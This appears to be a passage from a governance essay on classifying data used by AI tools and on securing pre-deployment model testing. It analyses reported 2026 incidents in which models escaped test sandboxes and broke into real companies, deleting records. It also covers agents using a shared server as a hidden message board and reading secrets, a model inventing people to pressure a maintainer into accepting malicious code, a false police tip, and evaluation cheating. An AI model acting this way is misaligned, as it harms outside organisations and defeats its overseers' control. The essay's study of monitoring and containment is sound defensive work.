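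Many controls depend on labels. Once someone marks a contract "confidential", the word processor stores that label in the file, and the mail system can block the file from going to an outside address. This works well if information stays in documents, a person classifies each one, and deleting every copy removes the information, but these conditions often don't hold with AI tools.

### AI material that older schemes miss

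When someone pastes three paragraphs of a contract into a prompt, the prompt can be as sensitive as the contract, but the classification label stays in the file. Outputs have no label either. The simplest rule is to give each output the highest classification of anything the model used to produce it. This works for a summary of one document, but when an assistant searches thousands of files, a harmless answer about holiday dates can become "restricted" because one restricted file turned up in the search. The rule can also set the classification too low. For example, an assistant might work out what unannounced product the company is building from job adverts, room bookings and invoices that are all classified as internal.

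Agent logs can contain every file an agent read and every password it came across. Security staff need the logs to investigate incidents, but the logs are also a second copy of sensitive data that more engineers may be able to read than the original. A sensible standard would split the logs, for example by requiring the company to keep a record for one year of who ran the agent and which files it opened, but to keep the full text for only 30 days, in restricted storage.

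Evaluation answer keys need protection even when a leak would harm nobody directly, because a model that has trained on the key will score well without having the ability that the test measures. One of the 18 senior practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) described how hard it is to build tests that a model has not already seen in training. A classification scheme that covers only which people may read a file is therefore not enough, because the key also has to stay out of training data and away from internal agents.

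Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. That dataset may combine customer emails, contracts and support tickets, each with its own class and deletion date. An email deleted from the mail system stays in the fine-tuning set. Even if it is deleted there too, a model already trained on it is still influenced by it and may reproduce it. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes "model inversion", in which an attacker reconstructs sensitive training data by analysing a model's answers. In the company's 2026 study of data breaches, this was the most expensive type of AI incident, at an average of $6.07 million, and only 40% of the organisations used access controls on AI models and data. A cautious standard would give a fine-tuned model the highest class of its training data and require a record of the datasets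 used, so that the organisation knows which models to retrain or retire when it must delete a customer's data.

Search tools create another kind of copy. Many assistants find relevant passages by splitting documents into chunks and storing an embedding of each, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), an analysis of IBM's study, notes that retention schedules written for document systems often omit chunks, embeddings and stored prompts, which can remain after the original document is deleted. But deleting everything quickly is not always safe, because prompts and agent logs may be business records that a company must preserve for a lawsuit.

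### Summarising a confidential contract

A procurement manager has a meeting in an hour about a 60-page supplier contract marked "confidential" and wants an AI assistant to summarise it.

The company's policy has to extend the protection of confidential information to AI tools and name who can approve a tool. If it names no approver, the manager's question may go back and forth between the IT department and the lawyers without anyone having the authority to say yes. The meeting will be over by then, so the manager has a strong reason not to ask.

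The standard has to settle four more practical questions.

| Question | Requirement | Control | What can happen if the standard is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools may staff use? | One named assistant for confidential files | The browser blocks uploads of labelled files to other AI services | The manager uses an assistant built into the word processor, assuming the IT department approved it |
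| Which account? | A company account | Company sign-on, with personal log-ins blocked | The manager opens the approved assistant through a personal account with consumer terms |
| What may the supplier keep? | Nothing after 30 days, and no training on company data | Contract terms and account settings | The text remains with the supplier after the company deletes its own copy |
| What does the company log? | User, time and file name, for one year | Automatic logging | After a breach at the supplier, nobody can tell which contracts leaked |

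Built-in assistants are common, especially in large companies. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, which Ipsos carried out for the UK government, found that 57% of large businesses using AI had integrated it into existing systems such as office software. In the same survey, 73% of businesses that handle digital data said they would be uncomfortable with an outside company training AI on it, so the terms on training also matter to most of them.

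Under the procedure, the manager signs in to the approved assistant with a company account and uploads the file. Uploading is better than pasting because the browser can read the file's label. The manager checks the summary against the contract, saves it in the contract's folder with the same label, and deletes the chat that day. If the procedure doesn't cover the steps after the upload, the summary will probably end up in an unlabelled email to everyone at the meeting.

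Even these careful rules overlook other parties' rights over the data. The company chose the class according to its own interests, but the contract may also forbid sharing its terms with third parties, including the assistant's supplier. Ownership can be even harder to establish. A consultant on underwater vehicles described to Bosch and colleagues a case in which one company's sensor was on another's vehicle, a third company managed the data, and an energy company claimed the data because the pictures showed its field. Because the label doesn't show whose permission is needed, the procedure also needs to have the manager check the confidentiality clause. Alternatively, the company can negotiate standard terms that allow sharing with approved AI suppliers.

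### Two leaks from 2023

In spring 2023, according to Korean press reports, staff in Samsung's semiconductor division pasted source code and a meeting transcript into ChatGPT within about three weeks of the company allowing its use. Samsung had warned them not to enter sensitive material, but the chain broke at enforcement because no control blocked the paste. Samsung first limited prompts to 1,024 bytes, which made it harder to paste a whole program but could still let a password through. In May it banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices.

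Companies had fewer options then. OpenAI introduced a business version of ChatGPT that August, with no training on customers' data by default, and Samsung presented its own model, Gauss, in November. Companies can now routinely buy approved accounts with negotiated terms, so they have much less excuse for only warning their staff.

Microsoft's AI researchers published a link to training data they meant to share, but the link gave access to an entire storage account. The security company Wiz found 38 terabytes of data there, including passwords, more than 30,000 internal messages and backups of two employees' computers. Microsoft withdrew the link two days after Wiz reported it in June 2023, and said the link had exposed no customer data.

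The researchers correctly classified the data they meant to share as fit for publication, but the link's permissions were far broader than they intended, so the failure was between the sharing procedure and the control. Microsoft said that its scanner had flagged the link but that the company had wrongly treated the finding as a false positive. It has since widened automatic scanning for links with excessive permissions or distant expiry dates. Similar mistakes remain common, and IBM (2026) lists cloud misconfigurations as one of the two most frequent causes of breaches targeting AI models or applications, at 27%.

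### How common unapproved use is

"Shadow AI" means AI tools that staff use without their organisation's approval. One of the most prominent recent figures, 45%, is easy to misread because Verizon describes it in two ways. The telecoms company's annual breach report, as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI continues to expose company IP* (2026), gives 45% as the share of employees who regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not". The press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), puts employees' use of unapproved AI at 45%, up from 15% a year earlier.

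On company devices, 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts, which is a better indication of unapproved use. If the same share applies to regular users, about 30% of employees (0.45 × 0.67) regularly use AI this way. This figure only approximates unapproved use, because a company may permit some personal accounts, and staff may use unapproved tools on their own phones. The data come from 2025, and Verizon sells security services. Employees submitted source code more often than any other type of data, as in the Samsung case.

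IBM's figures measure harm rather than use. IBM (2025) reported that one in five organisations had suffered a breach due to shadow AI. ComplexDiscovery reports that incidents involving shadow AI reached 43% of the sample in IBM's 2026 study. Some of the increase may come from the change in wording, since an incident can "involve" an unapproved tool that did not cause it.

The Ponemon Institute carried out both studies using the same design, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analysed them. The 2026 study drew on 3,558 interviews and covered 602 organisations in 16 countries and regions, all breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The 2025 study covered 600 breached organisations. Neither study used a random sample, so the figures do not show how common shadow AI incidents are among organisations in general.

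### Policies in draft and policies in force

The same studies show why a draft should not count as a policy. In 2025, 41% of the breached organisations had no AI governance policy, 22% were developing one and 37% had one in place. In 2026, 35% had none, 33% were developing one and 32% had one in place. The share that had at least started on a policy rose from 59% to 65%, but the share with a finished policy fell. Each study drew a different sample, so the fall doesn't mean that organisations abandoned their policies.

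Organisations with a finished policy may also not check whether it is followed. In 2025, IBM found that only 34% of organisations with an AI policy regularly audited for unapproved AI. Since 37% of the sample had a policy, that is about 13% of all the organisations surveyed.

The UK survey is better evidence about ordinary businesses because it weighted its results by size and sector to represent the UK business population. It covered 4,450 businesses, by telephone or online, between October 2025 and January 2026. Among the 1,870 that used AI, 17% had a policy or guidelines on it (5% formal and written, 12% informal). The survey's executive summary reports 17% as the share with no policy, but the detailed results contradict this. Many of these businesses are sole traders with no staff to instruct, and only 3% of sole traders had a written policy, compared with 22% of medium-sized businesses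 and 56% of large ones.

Of the businesses with a policy or guidelines, 62% included guidance on AI's access to company data and files. So about one in ten businesses using AI (0.17 × 0.62) had even an informal rule on what the procurement manager needed to know. The survey did not measure whether staff followed these rules.

### Rules written after adoption

Bosch and colleagues looked more closely at organisations in this position through 18 interviews in March and April 2026 with practitioners in fields including telecoms, defence, banking, government and business software. They chose interviewees for variety and partly through their own contacts, so the interviews can illustrate how rules develop but not how often they develop that way.

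The head of a national government's digital platform reported that 94% of staff (elsewhere in the paper, 94% of development staff) used generative AI daily while the organisation was still writing its policies. "We don't have policies related to the AI, so we're like a wild west," the platform head said. The team had nevertheless strictly prohibited giving the AI model real personal data, and its software masks such data before the model processes it.

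This team had a standard and a control before there was a policy above them. That is much better for the citizens whose data the platform handles than a signed policy with no masking. But the rule came from one team's judgement, and without a policy from senior management it may not survive a change of team leader. Masking also works better for some data than for others. Software can replace a name or identity number with a placeholder, but the confidential part of a supplier contract may be the price and terms that the manager wants summarised.

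The researchers rate governance on a five-level scale. At level 2, guidelines exist but nobody enforces them. At level 3, organisations have explicit policies and approved tools, and at level 4 they build the policies into tools and working processes. Most of the business software firms were at level 2 or 3. A retail bank was the clearest example of level 4 because it required human review for every AI system. The bank enforced this rule well, but its engineering lead still reported a "significant issue" with staff copying AI-generated material into their work without any record of where it came from.

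### Bans and approved tools

After a leak, banning AI tools is the quickest response. A ban needs no supplier negotiations and is easy to explain, and blocking AI sites on the company network will stop some people. Others will switch to their phones, where the company has no logs and no control over data retention.

Survey evidence suggests that hidden use is common. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that 66% of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. Three days earlier, *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) put the use of unapproved tools at two-thirds of workers. The two articles may describe the same survey, apparently linked to the software company PagerDuty, so they should not count as independent confirmation. The 66% figure also does not show that bans fail to reduce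 use, because even more people might have used the tools without a ban. Some workers may have hidden their use for reasons other than a ban, such as not wanting a manager to know how little time a task took.

A fair test would compare similar teams, some with a ban and others with an approved tool, and measure their AI use on company and personal devices. Without such evidence, a rough calculation shows how effective a ban would have to be. Take a company of 1,000 people that matches Verizon's figures, with 450 regular AI users, 300 of them on personal accounts. Suppose an approved tool persuades two-thirds of those 300 to switch, leaving 100 on personal accounts. A ban makes all use unapproved, so to leave no more than 100 unapproved users, it would have to stop at least 350 of the 450, or 78%. If it stopped only half, 225 people would still be using AI where the company couldn't see it.

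The calculation favours approved tools only if people switch to them, which depends on the tools being about as good as the ones they already use. It is also based on every user being equally risky. An approved tool may encourage people to enter more confidential material, and it concentrates that material with one supplier. The company should therefore settle the account, retention and logging terms before giving everyone access.

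Whichever approach a company chooses, it needs to find out which AI tools its staff use. ComplexDiscovery recommends looking at network traffic, browser data, sign-on logs and expense claims for AI subscriptions. From these checks, the company can learn which tasks, such as summarising long contracts, lead staff to unapproved tools, and provide an approved way to do them. But the checks will miss most use on personal phones, so a fall in recorded use after a ban is weak evidence that the ban worked.

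Bans are easier to justify for narrow classes of material. Few employees need an outside assistant to read model weights or evaluation answer keys, so a ban disrupts little work and people have less reason to evade it. For contracts, code and meeting notes, which many staff handle every day, an approved tool with enforced terms is probably safer than a ban.

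## Security of pre-deployment testing

Staff who use an approved AI tool normally get a model with its developer's safeguards switched on. Testers often switch some of them off to measure a model's full capability, so the test environment has to contain any behaviour those safeguards would have stopped. After models broke into outside systems during its own tests in 2026, Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth.

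Ordinary security classification schemes tend to rank a test environment as low-risk and give it little protection, because it holds invented companies and secrets rather than customer data or model weights. But the model being tested could get out and act on real systems. Cyber tests make this more likely because, as Anthropic points out, they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. Testing therefore needs its own security standard.

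### From "evaluate before release" to sign-off

Suppose a developer's policy reads, "We test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release", and makes the head of safety accountable. An outside company will run the hacking tests. Six steps lead from the policy to a result the developer can use.

| Step | What it has to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Which ability to measure, on which model, without which safeguards | Hacking ability of the release candidate, with cyber filters off |
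| Environment specification | What the model may reach | Four practice machines and nothing else |
| Vendor agreement | Who builds, checks and watches the environment, and who can stop a test | The vendor builds and watches, the developer checks, and either can stop the test |
| Pre-run check | Whether the real environment matches the specification | The developer's engineer tries to reach the internet from each practice machine |
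| Monitoring | What counts as leaving the scope, and what happens then | Any connection to an unlisted address ends the run and alerts the engineer on duty |
| Sign-off | Whether the test ran as planned, so that its result can count | The head of evaluations compares the network logs with the specification |

An in-house test doesn't need the vendor agreement. When two companies share a test, however, each can reasonably assume the other has checked the connections, so the agreement has to assign that check to one of them.

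Sign-off matters for the quality of the evidence as well as for security. If a model spent half a run attacking the wrong company, its score is a poor measure of how well it would have done against the intended target.

### The open connection at Irregular

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cyber tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model reached the internet and gained access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation.

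All three incidents involved test environments from the security company Irregular. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must find secret information hidden on another machine. The models kept their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that protect public versions.

Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, which supplied the environment, and says neither company knew about the open connection until the July search. It has not explained what each side thought they had agreed. The weak point in the handover was fairly clearly that nobody compared the environment with the description in Anthropic's prompts.

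In four of the runs, Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target, which shared a name with a real company's website, and attacked the real company instead. It obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records. Another run produced the software package described earlier, which 15 outside systems downloaded. In the remaining run, an internal research model also could not reach its target, then scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything.

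According to Anthropic, either company could have prevented this or made it less likely by testing every route to the internet before the exercises began, watching the logs live, or reading the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. A month later, Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

The rule against internet access was sound, so the open connection was an operational failure. The design was also at fault because it included no step that would reveal an open connection. This was the more serious failure, since a company has to expect some configuration mistakes.

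### How Anthropic revised its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic argued that the models had attacked real systems because they had mistaken those systems for part of the exercise. It was somewhat optimistic because the research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

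On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew part of this account. It had found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. It also now blamed the models' biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and their recklessness, meaning that they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

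The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed what it saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the package, behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of its restarts, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

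Anthropic also conceded that it should not have relied on the models' written reasoning alone to make strong claims about what they believed. Its attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak evidence, so what Mythos 5 "knew" remains uncertain.

The revision adds to the operational explanation, and Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But a containment standard can no longer assume that a model will stop when it finds a gap in the isolation. In a replica of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in these tests roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far simulation results apply to the real world, but even a much lower rate would matter over thousands of runs.

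### One supplier, four developers

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular had confirmed that the breaches disclosed by its customers Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were all part of the same issue. OpenAI's explanation was almost the same as Anthropic's. It said a misunderstanding with Irregular had left test systems online while the models' instructions described a simulation. Google was the last to disclose, in September, when it confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems.

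Constantin argues that this makes the episode mainly about managing a supplier, and much less about four developers losing control of four models. That argument is right about the containment but less convincing about the models, given what Anthropic found when it restarted its own.

The accounts do not fully agree. Constantin dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic dates its earliest to January and April, so the fault either lasted for months or kept coming back. Irregular said it told the relevant developers in late July, while Anthropic said it discovered its own incidents and notified Irregular on 27 July.

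If all four customers relied on the vendor's assurances, they had only one chance to catch a fault, even though each had its own security team. A developer that shares an evaluator with its competitors should therefore do its own pre-run check, and its agreement should require the vendor to tell it about any fault that another customer reports.

### What a sample of transcripts misses

Anthropic had a procedure for reviewing tests. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The sampling rate is not public.

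If each transcript has an independent chance r of review, the chance that reviewers see at least one of the six runs is 1 − (1 − r)⁶. This is about 6% when r is 1% and about 47% when r is 10%, so a company that read one transcript in ten would more likely than not have missed all six. It would need to review about 39% of its transcripts, or some 55,000 of the 141,006, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

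These figures overstate the chance of detection unless reviewers always recognise the problem when they open the right transcript. If they recognise it 80% of the time, the 47% falls to 39%. Four of the six runs came from the same exercise, so a company that sampled 10% of whole exercises would have had three chances to find an incident instead of six, and would have found one only 27% of the time.

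Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. When incidents are this rare, it is better to run a quick check on every transcript and a careful one on those it flags. Anthropic did this for its September review. It searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and then had Claude read the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the search flagged. The review found no other incidents as severe as the first four.

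Even a full search can miss incidents if the list of what to search is incomplete. The July review missed the January incident because Anthropic, in a hurry to disclose, had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked some. The company found them in August while gathering files for METR's independent investigation.

A pre-run check avoids most of these difficulties. The connection was presumably open in every run of the affected exercises, whether or not the model used it. Trying once to load a public website before any model started work would therefore have revealed it.

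### Deliberate internet access at the UK institute

That check would not have helped the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test that compared two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and the developers' cyber filters were off.

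In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond the task. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5, or about one in five. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases human vigilance had narrowly prevented it.

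This was a design failure, because the environment matched its specification but the specification was inadequate. AISI had decided whether the agents could use the internet but had set almost no limits on what they could do there. The prompts did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

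AISI had accepted the risk of open access for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it published a finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The open connection also let separate runs influence each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This is a security problem, and it also makes the later runs harder to interpret because those agents had help.

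AISI discovered the problem three days after it began, much faster than Anthropic did. Its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The early detection was partly luck, because Tor traffic is conspicuous and an agent that used only ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

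A test without internet access may understate what a model can do, because real attackers have that access. The developer may then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. But evaluators can often keep most of the realism without an open connection by supplying local copies of common tools, or by permitting a short list of sites and blocking the rest. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and decided after the incident that staff must justify internet access each time.

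AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and was resuming most of its testing. Other evaluators may eventually face similar requirements. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards, though it does not seek to impose them.

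### Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators

On 31 August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic also follows internally. It has resumed outside testing on these terms. Each practice corresponds to something that went wrong that summer.

| Practice | Break it addresses |
|---|---|
| Run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox, offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation | Irregular's machines were online, and nobody had checked |
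| Allow internet access only after working out with Anthropic whether monitors can reliably catch and halt out-of-scope actions | AISI allowed open access without a monitor built for the test |
| Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox first, under close human supervision | OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about |
| Confirm that the challenge has a solution | Claude could not reach its intended target, and some AISI prompts made the task look impossible |
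| State the targets, permitted actions and network limits in the prompt, as instructions | Anthropic's prompts asserted that there was no internet and set no limits on where to search |
| Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves its scope | Anthropic mostly reviewed samples afterwards, and AISI relied on general monitoring |

Changing the prompt from "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet" takes almost no effort. If someone leaves a connection open, the first wording becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated, while the second still applies. The experiments with Opus 4.7 suggest that clear limits would help with some models, but Mythos 5 carried on despite fairly strong evidence that it should stop, so a better prompt is not a substitute for closing the connection.

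How well live monitoring works also depends on what the monitor checks. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, those that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A rule that ends a run at the first connection to an unlisted address is not affected by the model's reasoning.

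Anthropic wants someone to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. This is the most important practice but also the least complete, because Anthropic does not specify who does the check or what record they keep, even though two companies had just misunderstood each other about that environment. A vendor agreement should name the person who runs the check and require the vendor to send the results to the developer. The developer can enforce this because the vendor reaches the model through the developer's interface. If the developer keeps the interface closed until the results arrive, a forgotten check only delays the test.

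### A false tip to the police

The practices apply to cyber tests, but models also act on real websites during more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes models that ran commands on an outside server, bypassed token or fee requirements for data, and submitted forms they should not have submitted. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

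The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model came to a police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in and sent the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

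The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. Rules that list forbidden actions typically have such gaps, because whatever the author did not think of remains allowed. A list of permitted actions would have been safer. For this task it could have been very short, for example allowing the model to read any page but submit data only on test sites that Anthropic runs.

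Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. When it searched widely earlier that month, it was looking for incidents on the scale of the break-ins. It told the police on 7 October according to news reports, or on 8 October according to its own report, which says it did so as soon as its technical review was complete. That was at least nine days after it found the tip, whereas in July it had notified the affected organisations three days after finding the incidents.

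The police had not known about the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but Anthropic did not control the filter and could not have counted on it.

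Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This will make some tests less realistic, but it is reasonable while the company does not know what else its instructions leave out. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked all the described cases when the company tested it. The tooling needed to pass this test, but the result is weaker evidence that it would block the next unexpected action, because Anthropic already knew which cases it had to stop.

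## Alerts, escalation and the authority to stop work

A monitor that catches a model breaking out of a test is useful only if the work then stops. Software can sometimes stop it automatically, for example by ending a run at the first connection to an unlisted address. Other signals are ambiguous, so a person has to investigate and decide whether to stop the work. A policy such as "Unsafe activity is stopped" gives that person little help, because it doesn't define "unsafe" or specify who should stop the activity.

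### What a stopping procedure has to settle

Companies handle such decisions through escalation, which means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it. The procedure has to settle seven points in advance, because an engineer just woken at three in the morning will struggle to negotiate them.

| Element | Question | Example for a test of a reduced-safeguard model |
|---|---|---|
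| Signal | What starts the process? | The model contacts an unlisted system, or an employee reports that it has |
| Severity level | How serious is it? | Severe, if the model may have left its test environment |
| Person paged | Who has to respond? | The security engineer on duty, or the head of security if the engineer does not answer within 5 minutes |
| Time limit | How long do they have? | 30 minutes from the first page |
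| Default action | What happens if they are still unsure? | The launch system stops the test |
| Decision right | Who may stop the test or let it continue? | The engineer may stop it alone, but only the head of security may let it continue |
| Conditions for restarting | What must happen first? | Someone outside the testing team confirms the cause in writing and tests the fix |

In this example, stopping a test requires less authority than letting it continue. A mistaken stop usually wastes some computing time and causes a delay, but continuing by mistake could harm another company. If the engineer needed permission to stop, that permission might have to come from the team whose results depend on the test.

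The time limits also add up. If a monitor takes 30 minutes to raise an alert and the responders take another 30 to decide, the model can keep working for an hour after the problem appears. OpenAI's mechanism for halting a model's output within 35 seconds, described earlier, shortens only the step after that decision.

### OpenAI's decisions from May to July 2026

The fullest public account of such warnings inside an AI company is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August. It covers the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, including several decisions by staff as well as the models' actions.

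When OpenAI designed its research environment, it let models install software through an internal package server and chose to give many workloads (separate training or test runs) the same credential for that server. Without needing a security flaw, agents misused the credential to leave files for one another, and by mid-May agents that were supposed to work alone were using the server as a message board. OpenAI had wanted its controls to show what each model did on the network, but a log entry under a shared credential is not enough to identify the run that produced it.

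Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said whom the team told, if anyone.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find one that is open. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI was running the test with reduced safeguards. The responders found agents using the package server as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

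A week later, the agents overloaded the server and it stopped working. On 5 July, responders opened a security incident and found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had gained administrator access to the server. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of the next day they had rebuilt the server, blocked the route to administrator access and stopped giving new workloads the shared credential. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

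Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer wanting to know whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face again. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed that its models were responsible.

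OpenAI had time to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which began 46 days after the team's observation in late May and 14 days after the June alert. The detection came on 19 July, about 54 days after the observation and 22 days after the June alert. Even that day, responders were slow compared with the agents. In the five and a half hours between that day's alert and the first stop, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors.

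OpenAI's own account is the only source for what staff knew in May. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the period they reviewed began on 26 June, while Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

### Why the warnings did not stop the work

The team in May and the responders in June both knew about the message board. Yet OpenAI writes that neither its existence nor the significance of agents communicating was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 July. They saw a compromised server and rebuilt it, which wiped the message board as a side effect. With a record of past alerts for each system, they might have learned about the board, because anyone opening an incident on the package server would have found the one from eight days earlier.

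The agents' behaviour was also hard to classify. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incidents. A port sweep normally suggests an intruder, but this one came from a hacking test, so the responders may have thought the test was working as intended, though OpenAI has not given their reasons. Basing severity levels on what the agent did would avoid having to classify its motive. The security advisory firm IANS similarly advises companies, in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), to set thresholds for behaviour such as scanning, unauthorised access and credential use, and to decide in advance what each one triggers.

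OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI writes in its technical report that this monitoring had concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that it also covered many large training runs. An anonymous employee gave TIME a similar account, saying that models under evaluation ran on a separate system with no monitoring by default (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026).

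This was a failure of coverage. OpenAI had considered internal coding and large training runs its highest risks because they could combine capable models with tools and access to sensitive systems. Those priorities were sensible, but the hacking tests also combined capable models with tools, and the models had fewer safeguards. OpenAI probably relied on the sandbox to make up for this, although staff had already seen agents reach the internet in May.

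The most serious mistake was the restart on 7 July, when OpenAI acknowledges it did not yet understand the wider implications of the message board and the unintended internet access. Its staff had fixed a flaw in the server without finding out why agents kept attacking it. The employee who spoke to Booth described a similar habit, saying that models had escaped sandboxes before and that OpenAI always tried to patch the holes but could not patch everything a creative model might do.

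The later investigation found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on apparently impossible tasks were looking for another way to get the answer. If responders had read the messages before the restart, they might have noticed this pattern and removed those tasks, or at least watched the agents working on them.

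OpenAI handled another case that summer more cautiously. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing evaluations had missed. Staff then built new evaluations from those failures, a step that the July restart lacked.

Jake Williams, an IANS faculty member, was especially critical of OpenAI for not adding monitoring once it knew that agents were targeting the package server. He called this "nothing short of negligence". The criticism is fair, since staff could have watched the server more closely without knowing why agents were attacking it. But the word "negligence" fits the organisation better than the people on duty, because the leaders who handled the July incident apparently did not know what others had seen.

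OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying post, published the same day, it wrote "should have". The evidence supports "should", because staff had found the message board and the forbidden internet access weeks before the break-in. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it tested its models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

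### The 30-minute rule

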